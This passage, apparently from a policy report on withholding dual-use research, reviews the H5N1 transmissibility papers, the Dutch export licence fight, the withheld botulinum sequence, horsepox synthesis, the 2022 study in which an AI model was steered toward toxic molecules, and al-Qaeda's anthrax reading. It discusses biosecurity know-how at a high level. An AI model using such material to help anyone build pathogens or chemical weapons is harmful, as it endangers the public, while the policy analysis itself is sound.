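| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | No, because the altered viruses didn't seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they seemed to be both |
| Would it help people who monitor the virus? | It might, since new field data made the genetic details look more relevant | Probably not soon, and it could distract them from changes that matter more in nature |
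| What would secrecy cost? | Other countries might cooperate less if the United States seemed to be keeping useful results to itself | Cooperation is essential, but these benefits were unlikely to arrive quickly |

The first row describes a disagreement about facts, in which eighteen people who had read the same paper and questioned its author couldn't agree on how dangerous the virus was.

It is hard to know why a unanimous board changed course in three months. The board said it did so because the researchers had clarified their results, and because members had seen unpublished data on how the virus was changing in nature and heard a classified security briefing. Michael Osterholm, who voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, wrote in a letter that leaked in April that he thought officials had planned a "one-sided" meeting to get the government out of a difficult position. He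 wrote that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that the board heard from nobody who monitored the virus in the field. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported the letter, and Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP's news. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had organised the meeting, rejected the charge and pointed out that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

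Both explanations may be partly right. The new information must have had some effect, since Osterholm himself changed his vote on Kawaoka's paper. But a board that wants people to trust a reversal should hear from experts who have nothing to gain from it.

In its March decision, the board also said that Fouchier's paper should not include additional information that would help someone make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread. Osterholm wrote in his letter that Fouchier had told members about a later, unpublished result, and CIDRAP thought the board was probably referring to that result. Osterholm complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

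*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody published a redacted version of either paper, so although people often cite the case as a test of redaction, it can't show whether redaction protects anyone or how much it hinders other scientists. It does show that a government needs to design controlled access before promising it. The delay gave the authors time to clarify papers that the board had apparently misunderstood, or at least saw differently three months later. But the public row also made two technical papers world news, and every reader learned which experiments the experts feared. Two years later, in *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had voted with the minority, was still lamenting the lack of agreement on oversight.

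### The Dutch export licence

The American board could only advise, but the Dutch government invoked export controls and told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, the public argument in the United States had surprised the Dutch government, and export control was the only legal tool it could find.

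Fouchier first said he would send his H5N1 study for publication without an export licence, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. The Dutch government later acknowledged that he had learned of the requirement very late.

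Erasmus then went to court over the principle. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Erasmus had received its licence and so had no grounds to sue. This left open the main question of whether the work was basic research and therefore exempt. The government took the result to mean that its export controls still stood.

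Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) includes an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped write the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. He thought Fouchier's position was not very coherent, because Fouchier called the work fundamental research in the legal dispute but elsewhere said it was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Many scientists could run into the same problem, because stressing a paper's practical benefits weakens their claim that it is basic research.

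Van der Bruggen noted that publishing in a Dutch journal would formally have needed no licence, although the paper would have spread worldwide within minutes or days. Fouchier had described his first results in Malta before anybody mentioned a licence. The licence requirement delayed one manuscript by a few weeks and led to three years of litigation, with no sign that it kept information from anyone who might misuse it.

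Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct and knew the code well. Van der Bruggen did not find this strange, since a code prompts people to think about a problem but doesn't settle whether they should do a particular experiment. The Dutch academy of sciences later recommended a small permanent commission that researchers could consult at any point in a project. The government preferred to rely on its existing offices, which, as van der Bruggen remarked, are not independent of it.

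### The botulinum toxin sequence

Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat botulism with antitoxins. In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported a toxin they had found while investigating a case of botulism in a baby. None of the antitoxins they tried worked against it. After consulting several federal agencies, they asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal normally requires. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported that the scientists wanted to withhold the sequence until someone had developed an effective antitoxin.

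A team from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin found that an existing, recently licensed antitoxin completely neutralised the toxin in mice and in cell cultures. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014, and the team's full study followed in June 2015. The CDC's Susan Maslanka told CIDRAP that the Californian team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, though she called this a guess.

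The false alarm lasted longer than it needed to. The CDC first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014, according to NPR (2014). The sequence came out 11 months later. If the CDC had received the strain in 2011 and worked at the same speed, the sequence would have been out by the end of 2012, well before the alarming papers appeared. A scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute told NPR that his colleagues could have "had a jump on things" with earlier information.

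Most of the avoidable delay therefore came from withholding the bacteria from other laboratories. Leaving the sequence out of a journal was a separate and more defensible decision. Paul Keim, a former chair of the national advisory board, praised the Californian team for noticing the danger and the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. But he thought the team should have shared the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and sent the sequence to other researchers in confidence. Because the team hadn't shared the sequence, other researchers had to work it out again. Keim suggested leaving such data with a third party that has no stake in the research, or setting a date by which the holder must release the data.

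A toxin doesn't spread from person to person. Lewis and colleagues judged that the worst outcome here was a new terror weapon, not a global catastrophe, and that the benefits of at least limited disclosure might outweigh the risks. That seems right. A few weeks of private testing by the CDC would have served the public better than 14 months of secrecy, and would have disclosed almost no sensitive information.

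### The horsepox paper

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination wiped it out. Only two official stocks of the virus remain, one in Russia and one in the United States. In January 2018 David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta described how they had used DNA from a commercial supplier to build horsepox, a related virus that is harmless to people. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox.

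Several people wrote to journals urging them not to publish the virus study, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*. Two journals rejected it, ScienceAlert reports. *PLOS ONE* referred it to a committee of editors and outside experts on dual-use research before publishing it. The two rejections, whatever the reasons for them, affected only where and when the study was published.

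The people closest to the decision still thought it was right. Thiel, the academic editor of the paper, argued in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that it did not greatly change the chance of smallpox returning. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans accepted that their work was dual-use research of concern and saw it as a warning that locking up the last stocks of a virus no longer guarantees safety. On the other side, Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) stressed that the difficulty of obtaining smallpox had contained the threat for 40 years.

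*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the US government and DNA manufacturers began to consider stronger and more consistent screening in response to the warning. The paper also says that many molecular biologists could follow the published procedure.

Together, these two points favour redaction. Officials needed to know that a team had succeeded and roughly what it had bought, and they could have learned both from a summary. Critics were worried about the procedure, and nobody has shown that publishing it helped screening more than the news alone would have. A redacted paper would have been less useful to other virologists, but they could have asked the team for the details.

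Public alarm also faded fast, so an outcry over one paper can't replace a rule that covers later ones. Koblentz observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that almost nobody reacted when the company that had paid for the horsepox work later announced that it had made another relative of smallpox.

### The toxic molecules of 2022

The first well-known case involving AI came from chemistry, and Sean Ekins recounted it at the National Academies workshop. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Ekins described it in 2022 in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their AI model normally gave molecules a lower score if they seemed likely to be poisonous, but the team had it look for poisonous ones instead. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria.

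The authors published the general finding and kept the molecules to themselves. The molecules seem to have stayed private ever since.

Withholding the list probably doesn't protect people much. Nobody had made the molecules, so nobody knew how many would work, and a chemist who wanted to use one would still have had to work out how to produce it. Pannu and colleagues describe this kind of work as explored only by computer. Anyone with a similar model and toxicity data could also generate their own list. The article did reveal the idea, and the requests for help with chemical weapons that Ekins later received are very direct evidence of an attention hazard.

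The researchers still had a good reason to publish. Most people who build such models had probably never considered this use of them, and a warning limited to security officials would not have reached them. Withholding the molecules was also sensible, because few honest readers needed them. But the researchers could not withhold the part of the finding most useful to a misuser without also withholding the warning.

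### What al-Qaeda read

People arguing about publication often cite al-Qaeda's attempt to make an anthrax weapon in the years before 2001. Documents American forces found in Afghanistan showed that project members had collected scientific journal articles, some decades old. *Anthrax revisited* cites US officials in Afghanistan who concluded in late 2001 that the attempt had failed.

People who favour withholding see this as proof that terrorists read scientific papers, while those who favour openness see it as proof that terrorists can read the papers and still fail. Studies of other groups support the second view. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reviewed research on would-be bioterrorists, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and found that it consistently emphasised their difficulties. One explanation is that developing biological weapons takes hands-on skill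 that people can't get from books.

Both sides can fairly cite the case, because they make different claims. It shows that published work can attract a group that wants to kill people, and that the articles this group had were not enough. It doesn't show that a more complete or more recent article would also have been useless. The war also interrupted the project, so nobody can say what a few more years would have produced. The disputed laboratory trials described earlier suggest that AI may now supply some of the advice these groups lacked.

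Withholding the articles would have done little to hinder al-Qaeda, because an editor in the 1950s could not have foreseen a terrorist reading them 40 years later, and by the 1990s they were widely available in libraries.

Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme. They also report that international condemnation of biological weapons between the world wars suggested to Japan that Western powers thought the weapons were useful. In both cases the harm came from revealing that important people were afraid, which cutting the methods out of a paper does not prevent.

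### How much the cases can prove

No known attack has used the bird flu papers, the botulinum sequence or the horsepox procedure, but four publications are too few to show that publishing them was safe. If each had a 1% chance of leading to a visible attack by now, the chance of seeing no attack would be 0.99⁴, or 96%. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.9⁴, or 66%. Someone who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only about 59%, and the difference between them matters a great deal for a virus that could cause a pandemic.

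Some misuse would also be invisible. A government weapons programme that learned something from a paper would not announce it.

Showing that withholding worked is just as hard. If nobody misuses a withheld sequence, the secrecy may have worked, or nobody may have wanted the sequence. A fair test would compare similar findings, some published and some withheld, but no such set exists. The nearest thing to a comparison is a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers reported that an altered mouse virus could overcome a vaccine. The finding raised fears about smallpox vaccines, but the researchers published it, partly because another team might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Some experts later said the paper had helped security by prompting work on smallpox drugs, while others thought it should not have been published. Twenty-five years later, the disagreement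 still can't be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the paper had been withheld.

The known cases aren't a fair sample either. People remember them because they led to arguments, while successfully kept secrets leave no record. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw away their virus stocks after a surprising result and never published it. If the stories are true, the evidence leaves out the most effective decisions to withhold. It also leaves out any decisions that quietly held back a useful treatment.

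Restrictions also ended or continued for unrelated reasons. The bird flu papers were published because a board reconsidered the danger and there was no system for sharing the details. The botulinum sequence was published because the original alarm was mistaken. Neither decision resulted from a new countermeasure, although most plans for a biological embargo make its end depend on one. The Paraphrase Project ended its main period of secrecy with a software fix. There seems to be no public case in which scientists withheld a biological method, developed a new vaccine or drug against it, and then published.

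### What carries over to AI

All four reviews began late. Fouchier had spoken in Malta before the board saw his paper, and *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* points out that the bird flu studies were ready for publication before officials fully knew what was in them. An AI system that can go from an idea to a draft paper in a day leaves even less time, so its owner needs to decide before starting it who will review a worrying result.

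In the botulinum case, the quickest way to end unnecessary secrecy was to let a capable laboratory check the danger. This still applies to findings made with AI, which may rest on a programming error or a poor simulation. An independent team can often find such mistakes on a secure computer within days. The bird flu dispute shows that a team withholding details also needs somewhere to send them. Schemes for receiving such details now exist for a few kinds of material, so a board in 2026 could not dismiss the idea as quickly as the meeting in Geneva did.

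However, a withheld AI design may not stay secret for as long as the botulinum sequence did. That sequence came from bacteria in one laboratory's freezer, and other scientists could not work it out without the bacteria, so the Californian team could protect the information by keeping the sample. A company that withholds an AI design does not have that control if other people can use a similar model. The poisonous molecules of 2022 are a better guide, because the researchers who generated them could withhold their list but could not stop others from making another one.

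Being first was less of an advantage than it looked, even before capable AI. Two teams studying bird flu reached the same general result within months of each other, using different experiments. Both had American government funding and worked on the same problem, so they weren't a random pair, but their results show that rediscovery can be fast when the question is obvious, and AI lets many more people ask such questions.

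AI helps much less with reproducing laboratory results than with reproducing designs. Both bird flu teams needed high-security laboratories, trained staff and live animals, and a model cannot supply the results of a ferret experiment that nobody has done. A team that has both untested designs and test results should therefore guard the test results more closely, since someone else may soon generate the same designs by computer.
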